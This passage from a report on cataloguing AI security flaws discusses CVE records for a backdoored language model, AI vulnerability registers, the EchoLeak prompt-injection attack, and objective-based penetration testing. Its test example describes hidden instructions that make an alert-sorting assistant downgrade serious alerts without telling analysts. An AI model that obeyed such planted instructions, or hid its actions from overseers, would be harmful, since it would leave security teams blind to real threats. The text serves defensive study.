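The first problem with the record is its list of affected versions. The list can name the base model, but the companies have all changed the parameters through further training. In the experiments described earlier, more training weakened one backdoor and strengthened another, so knowing a product's base model isn't enough to tell whether the product is affected. The CVE rules allow an "unknown" status, which assigners should resolve within a reasonable time. That would mean testing hundreds of products,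 many with undisclosed base models.

Matching flaws to products is already hard for ordinary software. At a July forum on AI-discovered flaws (CVE Program, 2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in one component to the products that contain it. Daniel Larson of CISA said it can be unclear who should assign identifiers for flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects.

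The backdoor also has no simple patch. The publisher can release a clean model, but each company would have to repeat its own training on it, and the old copies would remain online. Blocking the phrase stops only the trigger that the researcher found. A retrained model that ignores the phrase may still respond to a slightly different one, so a company can't easily confirm that the problem is over. Companies could learn about the backdoor from the record, but not when they were safe from it.

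Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the product's maker agree to publish once there is a fix, is harder for the same reasons. CERT/CC contacted no companies about its notice on classifiers. The backdoor at least has a publisher to contact, but a private warning to hundreds of companies would probably leak, and a public one would show attackers which model to study before anyone had a replacement.

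### Three registers made for AI

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, keeps a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records failures, including those that involve no attacker. One AVID report concerns a model that gives biased readings of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]".

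Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed all three projects. They found ATLAS the most suitable for security teams' daily work and treated OWASP's material as guidance rather than a database. AVID's website listed only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports.

The table shows roughly where EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, would fit in each register.

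| Register | What it counts | Entries for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Flaws in products | One, for Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| CWE | Types of weakness | A general type of injection, though CWE-1427 and excessive privileges also partly fit |
| ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Indirect prompt injection and a technique for getting data out |
| OWASP | Risks | Prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency |
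| AVID | Failures | No category for prompt injection; "information leak" is the closest |

The entries don't correspond one to one. One CVE record matches several techniques and several risks, while a technique such as indirect prompt injection applies to many products. Some differences are only in name. CWE gives "excessive agency" as another term for running with unnecessary privileges, a weakness programmers knew about long before language models. Other differences are in how problems are classified. AVID's taxonomy puts model inversion and model theft under security but anonymisation and encryption under performance, so someone looking for privacy problems would have to search both.

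A total of the entries in these registers therefore combines different kinds of things. A CVE record also doesn't show how an attack combined several weaknesses, as EchoLeak did. At the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys asked for CVE information to represent such chains better.

### Whether people classify AI flaws the same way

Counts of AI vulnerabilities vary widely by source. The security firm Wallarm reported more than 400 for 2024. Fluency Security objected in *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* that Wallarm had included almost any flaw connected with an API, the interface through which programs communicate, and concluded that the number specific to AI was fairly small. Both firms sell security products, but they disagree mainly about what counts as an AI vulnerability.

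Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted all 133 incidents studied into nine categories. This shows that the categories are broad, but it doesn't show that two people would use them in the same way. Backdoors, for instance, appear under both misuse and poisoning, and model extraction under both adversarial attacks and threats to intellectual property. The paper's results also conflict, as one passage lists misuse as the largest group, with 61 per cent of cases, while another lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures.

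In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a group of AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those involving adversarial attacks. Software can apply a definition to far more records than a person could, but if the definition is unclear, the software may only repeat one interpretation of it across thousands of records.

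A better test would be to have several people classify the same flaw reports separately and measure how often they agree. Piao and colleagues did this with passages from company policies and found close agreement, but those passages usually named the kind of flaw. A real report describes what happened, and the reader has to decide what kind of flaw it was. The CVE working group's mixed survey results suggest that even specialists would agree less often on real reports.

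### Testing what the whole system is for

In an ordinary penetration test, a security specialist tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that testers of AI systems should also try to make the system fail at its purpose. In their example, an attacker hides instructions in material read by an assistant that sorts security alerts, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert without telling a human analyst. A tester looking only for break-ins could miss this, because the attacker hasn't stolen a password or altered a database.

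This would meet their test for a successful attack as long as someone could observe the behaviour, and the tester's report would include how often the attack worked. This approach would help a company that had built a product on the poisoned model, because a tester could find out what the trigger made the product do without first deciding whether to blame the training data, the model or the application.

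A finding about one company's assistant can't replace a CVE record, because other users of the same model can't tell from it whether they are at risk. The company itself may not be able to tell from it what to repair. Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate their method with a worked example, which doesn't show how well the method would perform on real systems.

It can also be hard to show that an objective has failed. An assistant that sorts alerts will make some mistakes without any attacker. Suppose it wrongly downgrades 3 of 50 serious alerts with the hidden instructions present and 1 of 50 without them. Even if the instructions had no effect, at least three of the four mistakes would occur with them present about 31 per cent of the time. The tester would need many more trials, and the owner would have to set an acceptable error rate beforehand. An owner who set a generous limit could pass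 the test without making the assistant any safer.
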